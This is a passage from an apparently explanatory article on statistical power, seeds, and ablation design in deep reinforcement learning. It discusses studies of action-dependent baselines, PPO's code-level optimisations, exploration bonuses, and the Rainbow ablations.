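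The simulations in the 2019 paper agree with the formula. When the true difference was one standard deviation and scores followed a bell curve, the t-test detected it 28% of the time with five runs per arm, 56% with ten and 87% with twenty. A non-significant result from an ablation with five runs per arm therefore can't rule out an effect of that size, which the test would miss about 72% of the time.

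Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With five runs per arm and a spread of 722, only differences of about 1,050 points or more are significant. If the true difference is 700, any significant result will overstate it by at least half. This may help explain why a component that looked important in one paper's ablation matters less when someone repeats the experiment.

Testing at the 1% significance level raises the requirement from 17 runs per arm to 25. Researchers who compare a full algorithm with six reduced versions have six chances of a false positive. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of comparisons and here raises the requirement from 17 runs per arm to 26.

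Few experiments use nearly this many runs. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted the runs in 18 papers that used MuJoCo tasks at ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference. Eleven papers used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. They consider large numbers of runs impossible for language models, where one run can take weeks.

### The spread is itself a guess

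The formula needs σ, which researchers usually have to estimate from a few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 722 from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 430 to 2,080. Putting those limits into the formula gives between 6 and 138 runs per arm. The estimate of 17 runs is a reasonable central value, but a researcher who relies on it could have far too few.

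In an example from Colas and colleagues' 2018 paper, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with a one-sided test takes 17 runs per arm. If the pilot study underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the calculation gives 7 runs. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates it by at least that much.

Their worked example shows how unstable such estimates are. They compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's weights. The standard deviations were 1,341 and 990 with five runs each, but 1,086 and 1,454 with ten, so the version that varied less with five runs varied more with ten. The averages differed by 1,382 points with five runs, which wasn't significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1), and by 1,633 with ten, which was (p = 0.0037).

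The researchers chose ten runs by assuming that the true difference equalled the 1,382 points from their pilot. This is risky because a lucky pilot overstates the difference, which leads to too few runs. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter for the claim.

They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs per algorithm, followed by more runs than the formula prescribes. The advice is sound but a little awkward, since 20 runs per arm is already more than many comparisons need. It is often more practical to take σ from published runs of a similar algorithm on the same task. The task and algorithm have to match. On HalfCheetah, the 2019 paper found standard deviations of 1,313 for SAC and 1,508 for TD3, about twice PPO's.

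A fixed number of seeds can still help as a rule when σ is unknown. Sigaud's lecture slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, call 15 seeds generally sufficient. By the formula, 15 runs per arm can detect a difference of about one standard deviation.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

Researchers often give both arms the same list of seeds, as Henderson and colleagues did. This allows a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the arms for each seed and tests whether the average difference is zero. If a seed that helps one arm also helps the other, its luck cancels out. With a correlation of ρ between the two arms' scores, the formula becomes

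number of pairs = 2(z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈)² σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ².

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed in the PPO example, to about nine pairs. With no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs, and it makes small experiments slightly less able to detect a difference. Five differences give a less precise estimate of the spread than ten separate scores do, so the threshold for t rises from 2.31 to 2.78.

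The cascading effect suggests that the correlation will often be weak. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that with sticky actions, the agents had different experiences almost immediately, so the shared exploration seed did not keep them alike. Only the shared initial weights could have had a lasting effect, and they didn't reduce the spread much. Two arms with different rewards likewise diverge from the first update onwards. Colas and colleagues (2019) treat runs as unpaired.

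Pairing is more useful when the arms share something that keeps affecting them until the end of training. For example, both arms might start from the same pretrained network or learn in the same set of mazes, some harder than others. Pairing can also help when training is short. Sigaud suggests that researchers may vary the agent's seed while keeping the environment's seed fixed, as Haridevan and colleagues did with their drones. That removes one source of variation, but the result applies only to the conditions that the one environment seed produces.

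Sharing test conditions is safer, because a trained agent's weights no longer change. Nagarajan and colleagues did this with fixed starting positions. Sharing only a seed for random actions during the test would not have worked as well, because the same random actions would occur in different situations as soon as two agents made different moves.

Researchers can't tell from a small pilot whether pairing will help. With five pairs of unrelated scores, the measured correlation is below −0.5 or above 0.5 almost 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose between the paired and unpaired tests before they see the results. If they try both and report the lower p-value, they will get more false positives than planned.

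### Adding runs until the result is clear

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the difference turns out to be large. Training a few agents, testing, and training more only if the result isn't significant can save runs, but each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Five tests at the 5% level on a growing set of runs produce a false positive about 14% of the time.

Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop procedure keeps the total false-positive rate, α, at 5%. The researcher chooses the number of batches, K, and the number of runs per batch, N, in advance. After each batch, AdaStop runs a permutation test on all the scores so far, with a threshold set so that each test adds only about α/K to the false-positive rate. Training stops when the difference passes the threshold or the batches run out. With more than two algorithms, AdaStop also corrects for the number of comparisons.

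AdaStop's early thresholds are strict. With six batches of five runs planned for each of two algorithms, AdaStop can stop after the first batch only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores from the 2019 Colas paper, which differ by 0.93 standard deviations. With up to five batches of four runs per algorithm, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per algorithm on average. They compare this with 15 runs for a fixed-size test, but that figure is probably too low because it comes from a table whose column headings seem to be in the wrong order. The table shows a rank test detecting differences with two runs per algorithm, which is impossible according to the same paper. With the headings corrected,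 a t-test has a power of 78% with 15 runs and 84% with 20. AdaStop would then save about a third of the runs needed for the same power, rather than the fifth implied by the 15-run figure.

The 5% guarantee covers the claim that two algorithms' score distributions differ, which is weaker than the claim that one has a higher average. In simulations where the averages were equal but the distributions were not, AdaStop reported a difference up to 20% of the time. The worst case was an agent that scored about the same on 90% of its runs and much higher on the rest. Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for at least 30 runs per algorithm in total, even though many comparisons will stop sooner.

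The number of runs saved also depends on whether the algorithms differ. When the researchers compared SAC, PPO, DDPG and TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks, five runs per algorithm were enough to decide every comparison with SAC on HalfCheetah. The comparisons that used all 30 runs were the ones that found no detectable difference. An ablation of a component that does nothing would therefore usually use the full budget of runs. An optional rule that stops early when two algorithms look alike cut the walker comparisons to ten runs each, but the researchers left further proof of its reliability to future work.

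## Gains that came from something other than the claimed cause, 2018 to 2020

Running more seeds can show that one program outscores another, but not which difference between them is responsible. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups re-examined gains that the field had credited to a new kind of baseline, the clipping in PPO, and exploration bonuses. Each group looked for other changes introduced alongside the credited one and tried to separate the effects.

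### Baselines that depend on the action

PPO and TRPO are policy gradient methods, which estimate from each batch of experience how to change the policy network's weights to raise the return. In its simplest form, the estimate from one step is

g = Â ∇log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more probable, and Â is an estimate of how well things went afterwards. Since Â depends partly on luck, the estimates are noisy, and the algorithm has to average many of them.

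A baseline is a prediction that the algorithm subtracts from Â to reduce noise. Suppose a walker in some posture has two equally likely actions, which lead to returns of 1,010 and 990. Without a baseline, the algorithm greatly increases the probability of whichever action it took. If it subtracts 1,000, it slightly increases the probability of the better action when it takes that one, and slightly decreases the probability of the worse one when it takes that instead. Subtracting the same number for every action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, so an ordinary baseline, which depends only on the situation, reduces variance without adding bias (a systematic error in the direction).

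From 2017, several groups proposed baselines φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. Such a baseline should predict more of the outcome and so remove more noise. It does change the average direction, so these methods add a term to correct for that:

g = (Â − φ(s, a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s, a)]

where E is the average over the policy's actions. In theory the estimate is still unbiased. The groups reported faster learning, and the creators of one method, Stein control variates, reported variance up to six orders of magnitude lower.

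Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much variance such a baseline could remove at best. They split the total into three parts:

Σ = Σₛ + Σₐ + Στ

Σₛ arises because the agent visits only some situations, Σₐ because it tries only one action in each, and Στ because it sees only one of the many ways events could unfold after that action. The baseline affects only Σₐ, and a perfect action-dependent baseline reduces it to zero. The new baseline can therefore reduce the variance by at most the amount of Σₐ that remains under an ordinary baseline.

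An experimenter can measure these parts in a simulator by returning to the same situation, repeating the same action and letting events unfold differently. Tucker and colleagues did this while training TRPO on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a figure with arms and legs that has to walk without falling. When Â was the plain discounted return, Στ was much larger than the remaining Σₐ, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. They also tried generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard technique that reduces Στ by relying partly on the value network's predictions. With GAE, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But in practice a network has to learn the baseline, and the learned action-dependent baselines left about as much variance as the learned ordinary ones.

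### What the code did instead

If the new baselines didn't reduce variance, the reported gains needed another explanation. The researchers looked for it in the code that three of the groups had published.

The code for Q-Prop, one of the methods, divided the first term of the estimate by σ̂, the standard deviation of Â − φ in the current batch. Many policy gradient programs normalise in this way. But the code left the correction term as it was, which changes the average direction of the update to

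(1/σ̂) × (direction from measured outcomes) + (1 − 1/σ̂) × (direction from φ).

If σ̂ is 10, for example, only 10% of the direction comes from what happened to the agent, and the other 90% comes from the baseline network's predictions. These predictions are less noisy but may be wrong, so the code was accepting bias in exchange for lower variance.

Tucker and colleagues tested whether this mattered by dividing the correction term by σ̂ as well, which makes the estimate unbiased again apart from its scale. They trained ten agents with each method. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, and the original Q-Prop code beat both. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, all three performed almost identically.

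The variance reduction credited to Stein control variates came from correcting a poorly fitted value network, which left errors in the advantage estimates that any baseline could remove. When researchers added an ordinary baseline to the same code, variance fell by about as much. The code also fitted the action-dependent baseline to each batch before using it on that batch. This adds bias, and in the extreme case a flexible network can memorise the outcomes and leave the policy nothing to learn from. With the fitting moved to after the policy update, the two kinds of baseline performed equally well. The original order of fitting did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

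LAX, another of the methods, had two bugs in its code for continuous control. It used a different advantage estimator from the method it was supposed to improve on, a bug its creators had already corrected. It also measured the variance of an estimator that neither method used. With both bugs fixed, LAX no longer beat an ordinary baseline on these tasks. The other experiments in the LAX paper used separate code and were not affected.

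Q-Prop therefore still outperformed TRPO on the two continuous tasks, but the original explanation for its advantage did not hold. This matters to anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere, because its appeal was the promise of lower variance without bias. The learning curves come from only five or ten seeds per arm, too few to rule out moderate differences between arms that look alike. The variance measurements are stronger evidence because they don't depend on comparing final scores, but they apply only to the tasks studied. Tucker and colleagues suggest that action-dependent baselines may help where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff.

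Their measurements also pointed to a better target. Errors in the value network contributed far more variance than an action-dependent baseline could remove. One source of error was that the usual value network's inputs don't include the time left before the 1,000-step limit. The researchers gave the network two outputs, an average future reward r̂ and an offset V′, and combined them as

V(sₜ) = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ) r̂(sₜ) + V′(sₜ)

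where T is the last step. With γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is about 100 early in an episode and 9.6 when ten rewards remain. TRPO with this change outperformed TRPO with either kind of additional baseline on HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Humanoid, with five seeds per arm.

### The nine changes inside PPO

PPO was introduced as a simpler, more efficient successor to TRPO, and researchers widely credited its higher scores to its update clipping. Engstrom and colleagues found that the standard PPO code also contained nine code-level optimisations that the TRPO baselines lacked.

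Seven of the changes are the weight initialisation scheme, reward scaling, reward clipping, observation normalisation, observation clipping, the gradient limit and the falling learning rate. The code also used tanh activations, which keep each unit's output between −1 and 1. The last change, value clipping, applies PPO's idea of clipping to the value network. The network's training error is the larger of two squared errors, one for its new prediction and one for that prediction limited to within ε of the old one.

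The researchers had enough computing power for a full factorial study of four of these optimisations: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate. Turning each on or off gives 16 combinations. For every combination, they trained PPO agents with five seeds at each of several learning rates and kept the rate with the best average, which left 80 agents each for Humanoid and Walker2D. For each optimisation, they compared the final rewards of agents with it on and off, across all settings of the other three. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate each made a marked difference, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. The study doesn't show the individual effects of the other five optimisations.

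### PPO and TRPO with and without the optimisations

To separate the effect of clipping from that of PPO's code-level optimisations, Engstrom and colleagues created two more algorithms. PPO-M (for "minimal") keeps the clipping but drops the optimisations, while TRPO+ adds optimisations from PPO to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table. By the sample-size formula for comparing two averages, 80 runs per group can detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, much smaller than most studies of the time could detect.

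| Algorithm | Optimisations | Walker2D | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Humanoid, the optimisations add 132 points to PPO (806 − 674) and 444 points to TRPO (1,030 − 586). PPO scores 88 points more than TRPO without the optimisations (674 − 586), but 224 points less with them (1,030 − 806). The 95% confidence intervals of the four averages don't overlap. TRPO gains 312 more points from the optimisations than PPO does (444 − 132). Judging from those intervals, this difference is about ten times its standard error, so chance differences between seeds can't explain it.

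A typical paper would have compared only PPO and plain TRPO, and found that PPO led by 220 points. The share of that lead attributed to the optimisations depends on the order in which the changes are made. Going from TRPO to PPO-M and then to PPO, the algorithm contributes 88 points and the optimisations 132, or 60% of the lead. Going through TRPO+ instead, the optimisations contribute 444 points, or 202% of the lead, and the switch to PPO then loses 224. Both percentages are correct, because when factors interact this strongly, there is no single answer to how much each one contributed.

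Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO doesn't seem to affect the reward significantly when both use the optimisations or neither does. The Hopper results are consistent with this, since PPO leads by 99 points without the optimisations and 47 with them, but on Humanoid, switching from TRPO+ to PPO lowers the reward by more than the optimisations add to PPO. Their narrower claim, that the optimisations explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, is better supported. The optimisations account for at least half of that advantage on all three tasks, whether they are added before or after the switch from TRPO to PPO.

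Despite their names, the paper's "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement" are both maxima, each the larger of two absolute differences. For Humanoid they are 224 and 444, while the actual averages are −68 for switching from TRPO to PPO and +288 for adding the optimisations. Real averages would have made the optimisations look even more important relative to the algorithm. But neither the maxima nor the averages show that PPO beats TRPO without the optimisations and trails it with them.

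The comparison also varied more than the algorithm and the use of optimisations. PPO used the fixed set of optimisations from OpenAI Baselines, whereas the researchers searched for the best combination for TRPO+ and let its limit on policy change vary during training. On Humanoid, they also gave TRPO+ a GAE parameter of 0.85, which relies more on the value network than the 0.95 used for PPO, PPO-M and TRPO. Some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead may therefore come from tuning.

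### PPO without clipping

The researchers then removed the clipping and kept the optimisations. They set ε to 10³², so that no update could reach the limit, and searched for the best settings. This version averaged 2,867 on Walker2D, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. All three averages are higher than PPO-M's, so PPO did better with the optimisations alone than with the clipping alone, although the confidence intervals overlap on Walker2D.

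PPO without clipping scored 25 points more than PPO with clipping on Humanoid, but 425 points less on Walker2D, where the intervals are well apart. Engstrom and colleagues describe the difference as small, which is fair for Humanoid but not for Walker2D. The unclipped agents also trained with policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A low learning rate keeps updates small, as clipping is meant to do. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can often do without clipping if something else limits its updates, but not what would happen if only clipping were removed.

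Clipping did not keep the probability ratios within its limit. At the start of an update, the new policy is identical to the old one, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. The first gradient step can therefore push some ratios past the limit, where the objective is flat and provides no gradient to bring them back. On Humanoid, the largest ratio regularly exceeded 1 + ε in both PPO and PPO-M.

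The optimisations also changed how the policy moved during training. In PPO-M, the KL divergence between successive policies tended to rise as training went on. In full PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell, even though the clipping rule was the same. The falling learning rate is an obvious possible cause, but this comparison switched all the optimisations together, so it can't isolate the learning rate's effect.

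### A similar comparison with a different result

Tomar, Shani and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) while testing their own algorithm. They trained "minimal" and "loaded" versions of PPO and TRPO for ten million steps, with five runs each.

| Task | PPO, minimal | PPO, loaded | TRPO, minimal | TRPO, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1281 | 2051 | 2382 | 1979 |
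| Walker2D | 424 | 1490 | 2454 | 4473 |
| Humanoid | 448 | 529 | 449 | 4414 |

On Humanoid, the minimal versions of PPO and TRPO tied. The additions raised PPO's score by 81 points and TRPO's by 3,965. They also helped TRPO more in the earlier study, but the difference between the two gains is more than ten times as large here. The two studies disagree on Walker2D, where PPO beat TRPO+ by 242 points in the first but lost to TRPO with the additions by 2,983 in the second.

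The most likely reason is that PPO was badly set up for such long runs. Tomar and colleagues used the settings from the original PPO paper, and on some tasks PPO's score peaked at around a million steps and then declined. Its score of 1,490 on Walker2D is less than half of what Engstrom and colleagues obtained after tuning. The loaded versions in the table also add GAE, a separately published technique, so the gains can't be attributed to code-level optimisations alone.

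Tomar and colleagues say that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO, but PPO was slightly ahead in the loaded versions on Hopper, with wide confidence intervals for both. Still, neither study supports the claim that clipping made PPO better than TRPO. Tomar and colleagues' own algorithm penalises large policy changes without strictly forbidding them, and it matched or beat TRPO on most of the six tasks, so TRPO's strict limit isn't necessary for good performance.

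### Exploration bonuses on a single learner

In some games, an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random, a method known as ε-greedy, almost never finds a reward. An exploration bonus gives it something else to pursue in the meantime. The agent learns from

r = e + βi

where e is the game's own reward, i is a bonus for novelty and β sets the bonus's weight.

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, added exploration bonuses to DQN and tested it on 14 Atari games that had been difficult for earlier methods. They reported that DQN learned significantly faster with bonuses than with ε-greedy exploration alone. Later papers claimed record scores, especially on Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. But the agents in these papers often differed in their learning algorithm, length of training and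 tuning as well as their bonus. Some played with sticky actions and others without.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed those differences. Every agent used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and ran five seeds. They compared three kinds of bonus:

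- Pseudo-counts estimate how often the agent has seen a situation and pay a bonus of 1/√N for N visits, so a situation seen 100 times earns a tenth of the bonus for one seen once.
- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) pays for situations in which a network predicts the consequences of the agent's action badly.
- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar screens, and the bonus is the size of the error.

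They also tested NoisyNets, which pays no bonus but adds random noise to the network's weights.

On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. The pseudo-count method from 2016 reached about 5,000 and matched the newer bonuses. Every method scored higher than its creators had reported, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger learner than the DQN variants they had used. Much of the apparent progress from one bonus to the next could therefore have come from better learners.

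On most of the other games that researchers regard as hard to explore, the bonuses lost their advantage, and there was no visible difference between them and ε-greedy. On Gravitar, ε-greedy won by a clear margin. Researchers had originally classed these games as hard to explore because DQN with ε-greedy failed at them. ε-greedy was competitive when used with Rainbow, which suggests that some of the games had been hard for DQN to learn rather than hard to explore.

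On the standard Atari training games, most of which need little exploration, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game except Seaquest. ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy. An exploration bonus changes what the agent learns to maximise, so it can draw the agent away from points that are easy to find.

The finding that bonuses help on Montezuma's Revenge held up. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to bonuses on other games, because the researchers tuned them only on that one. They also tested RND without other techniques that its creators had found critical to its performance, and some newer agents train ten times as long as those in the study. The results don't refute the 2015 paper, which compared bonuses with ε-greedy on the same DQN learner and used a bonus that the later study didn't include. A bonus may help DQN on a game where Rainbow doesn't need it. Because the effect of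 a bonus depends on the learner and the game, a high score on one game with a new learner is weak evidence for the bonus itself.

### The same problem in 2025

Researchers continued to treat different codebases for the same algorithm as equivalent. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues identified 23 such papers from 2017 to 2024. Some used a substitute for the original code, and others switched between codebases within one set of experiments.

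One study ran PPO from five popular libraries on 56 Atari games, with matching hyperparameters and five runs per game. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat a professional human tester's score, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. The algorithm's code may not have been at fault, but anyone who copied the example would have had the same problem. RLlib's results remained unexplained.

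The three better libraries performed about equally overall, but their average scores differed significantly on nine games. Testing 56 games at the 5% level should produce about three false positives, and Hundal and colleagues don't report a correction for this. With the Bonferroni correction, the differences on four games remain significant: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

One cause was that Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL capped episodes at 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while OpenAI Baselines allowed longer ones. On Atlantis, OpenAI Baselines had an average score of 2,088,141, more than twice that of the other two. When the researchers imposed the same limit on it, the average fell to 848,218 and the difference was no longer significant. The same change resolved the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis. Part of the gap on Atlantis may not have reflected a difference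 in skill, since a competent player collects more points in a longer game.

They also suspected two differences in how the libraries handle gradients, but the gaps remained after they switched those features off. On Chopper Command, OpenAI Baselines still scored 914 with the shorter limit, compared with 5,519 and 6,057 for the other two libraries. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later suggested timeouts and value clipping as possible causes of the remaining gaps. Value clipping was one of the nine optimisations that Engstrom and colleagues had listed five years earlier.

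Hundal and colleagues used Stable Baselines3 to repeat three of Islam and colleagues' 2017 DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah. A batch size of 128 was again the best. But the network with layers of 400 and 300 units no longer beat one with two layers of 100, and unscaled rewards no longer beat the alternatives. They say two of the three outcomes flipped, which is a little strong, because both went from a clear winner to no detectable difference. With five runs per setting, new seeds could also have caused some of that change. To isolate the effect of the code, they would have needed to rerun the original codebase alongside the new one.

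## How ablation experiments are designed and what each design can show

Engstrom and colleagues had to train both TRPO and PPO with and without the optimisations to see that the optimisations helped TRPO more. Most ablation studies train fewer combinations, and the effect they report for a component depends on which combinations the researchers chose.

### Four designs

Suppose a full system consists of a base system plus k components, and let f(S) be the average score of agents trained with the set of components S.

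In a removal design, researchers train the full system and k versions that each lack one component. The effect of component A is

f(all) − f(all except A).

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, calls this design leave-one-out. It requires k + 1 arms and shows whether someone who already has the full system could do without A. The result is misleading when another component can do A's job, because removing A then hardly lowers the score and A looks useless.

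In an addition design, researchers train the base system and k versions of it, each with one extra component. The effect of A is f(A alone) − f(base). This also takes k + 1 arms. A component that works only alongside another will look useless in this design, and one that fixes a weakness in the base system may look more valuable than it is in a full system without that weakness. In the cumulative version described in the guide, researchers add components one after another until the system is complete. The gains sum to the total improvement, but each gain depends on the order in which the components are added.

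A factorial design covers all 2ᵏ combinations. For two components, the interaction is

f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(base),

which is zero if each component adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Six components require 64 arms instead of seven, but each arm needs fewer runs. With one run per arm, 32 agents have A and 32 don't, and the same is true of every other component. A removal design with 32 runs per arm would take 224 runs. The factorial average does include many combinations that nobody would use, and a small average effect may hide a large benefit in the one system that matters.

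An interaction is harder to detect than a difference between two arms because its estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. In the earlier PPO example, detecting a difference of 700 points took 17 runs in each of two arms, or 34 agents. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take 34 runs in each of four arms, or 136 agents.

In the fourth design, researchers draw a random value for every choice, train an agent, repeat this many times and compare the configurations that have A with those that don't. They can set the number of runs to fit their budget and can include choices with many possible values, such as the learning rate. The design estimates the average effect of A across the sampled ranges, so different ranges can give a different answer. If most of the sampled configurations fail to learn at all, the average is weak evidence of A's effect in a working system.

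### Two components that do the same job

An invented example shows how much results can differ between designs. Components A and B are substitutes, perhaps two ways of keeping updates small. Agents score 0 with neither component and 100 with either one or both. The table adds two more invented cases in which agents also score 0 with neither and 100 with both.

| Invented case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Removal effect of each | Addition effect of each | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
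|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 50 |
| Independent | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | +100 | 50 |

If an agent averages 100 points with either or both of two components and 0 with neither, the components are substitutes. A removal study gives each component an effect of 0, but a researcher who therefore deleted both would lose all 100 points. An addition study gives each an effect of 100, which wrongly suggests that the two together would add 200. A factorial design measures all four averages, and the interaction of 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100 shows that the components overlap completely.

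The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. In an ablation, a component's Shapley value is the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the components could be added. If two components are substitutes, each gains 100 points when added first and 0 when added second, then each has a Shapley value of 50. The values always sum to the total improvement. The averages given earlier for the Humanoid scores of Engstrom and colleagues are Shapley values: 288 points for the optimisations and −68 for using PPO in place of TRPO, which sum to PPO's lead of 220.

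But the Shapley value is 50 in all three rows of the table, even though the practical advice differs. You can drop a substitute without lowering the score, while dropping an independent component halves it and dropping a complement reduces it to zero. For substitutes and complements, no single change to the system would change the score by 50.

*ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among machine-learning models, reports a real case of overlap between two inputs, each model's name and its description. Each input was useful without the other but added much less when the system already had the other, so removing one at a time hid how useful each could be.

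Exact Shapley values for six components require the averages from all 64 arms, and the same averages are enough to calculate the interactions. *HyperSHAP* (2025) calculates both for hyperparameter settings. Publishing the interactions with the Shapley values avoids most of the problem, because the interactions distinguish the three cases that the Shapley values merge.

### Rainbow and the removal design

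The best-known ablation in deep reinforcement learning is in the paper that introduced Rainbow. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, added six published improvements to DQN:

- Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another, which reduces overestimation.
- Prioritised replay trains more often on stored experiences that the network predicted badly.
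- Dueling networks estimate how good a situation is separately from how much better each action is than the rest.
- Multi-step learning counts the rewards from several steps, three in Rainbow, before relying on the network's own prediction.
- Distributional learning predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, not just the average return.
- Noisy Nets are the noise-based exploration method that Ali Taïga and colleagues later compared with bonuses.

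The researchers trained agents on 57 Atari games. A full run took about ten days on one GPU. They scaled each game's scores so that random play was 0% and a human expert was 100%. Rainbow's median score across the games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN.

"Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested the Rainbow agent with one component removed at a time. The median score fell furthest without prioritised replay or multi-step learning, and full Rainbow beat either of those versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect. That version matched full Rainbow for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. Performance was worse overall without Noisy Nets, although some games improved slightly. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning made little difference to the median, because each helped on some games and hurt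 on others.

Double Q-learning looks much more important in an addition design, where the median was 79% for DQN and 117% for double DQN. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's distributional component was already preventing overestimation. It can't predict returns above 10, which their agents often earned, so Rainbow tended to underestimate. If so, the two components are partial substitutes. They expected double Q-learning to matter more with a wider range of predictions, and could have tested this by training agents with and without double Q-learning at two ranges.

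The two designs rank some components differently. Adding dueling networks to double DQN raised the median from 117% to 151%, while adding prioritised replay raised it only to 140%. In the removal study, prioritised replay was crucial and dueling networks were nearly dispensable. These medians come from several papers with different code and settings, so the comparison is rough. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists prioritised replay and multi-step learning among the most important contributors to Rainbow. That is a fair account of the effects of removing parts of Rainbow on Atari, but it doesn't show what to add to a different agent.

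### The same components from both directions

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated that the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours. Their estimate assumes five runs of five days on each of 57 games, which covers only one version of the agent. At that rate, testing the full agent and the six versions with one component removed would take about 240,000 GPU-hours. Testing all 64 combinations of the six components would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or about 250 years on one GPU.

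"Revisiting Rainbow" tested whether researchers with much less computing power would have reached the same conclusions as the original Rainbow paper. It used four small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, where training took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, and MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, where each run took 12 to 14 hours on a GPU. On both sets, the experiments added each component to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow.

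Each agent took little compute to train, so the researchers trained 100 per arm on the control tasks and 10 per arm on MinAtar. They first tried 10 on the control tasks too, but the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion.

As on Atari, the combination of all six components was the best agent overall. Distributional learning was less consistent than on Atari. Adding it to DQN lowered the score on some tasks, such as the pendulum task Acrobot and the miniature Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, as on MountainCar and Seaquest. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, it seemed necessary. These experiments differ from those on full Atari in many ways, including network size, so the study can't show why distributional learning was more reliable on Atari. It does show that a component's effect in one set of tasks may not carry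 over to another.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also ran a small factorial experiment on 60 full Atari games, with five runs per arm. They varied the loss function, which measures DQN's prediction errors, and the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. The squared error penalises large errors heavily, whereas the Huber loss, DQN's usual choice, grows more slowly once an error is large. The Huber loss tended to do better with the older RMSProp optimiser, and the squared error with the newer Adam optimiser. Testing the losses with only one optimiser would have favoured one of them without revealing that the result depended on the optimiser.

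On the small tasks, DQN with Adam and the squared error did much better than DQN with the Huber loss, and sometimes beat full Rainbow. How much Rainbow's six components appear to help therefore depends a good deal on which version of DQN they are added to.

### Sampling configurations at random

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied more than 50 choices in PPO-type algorithms, far too many for a factorial design. They built one program that offered every choice as an option and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies, including Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

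When the researchers sampled every choice at random, the agents learned little or nothing. This is unsurprising with so many choices. If each of 50 choices had a 5% chance of taking a ruinous value, for example, only 8% of configurations would avoid all of them. The researchers therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture and normalisation, putting together those they expected to interact. In each experiment they sampled only the choices in one group, plus the learning rate, and kept everything else at settings known to work.

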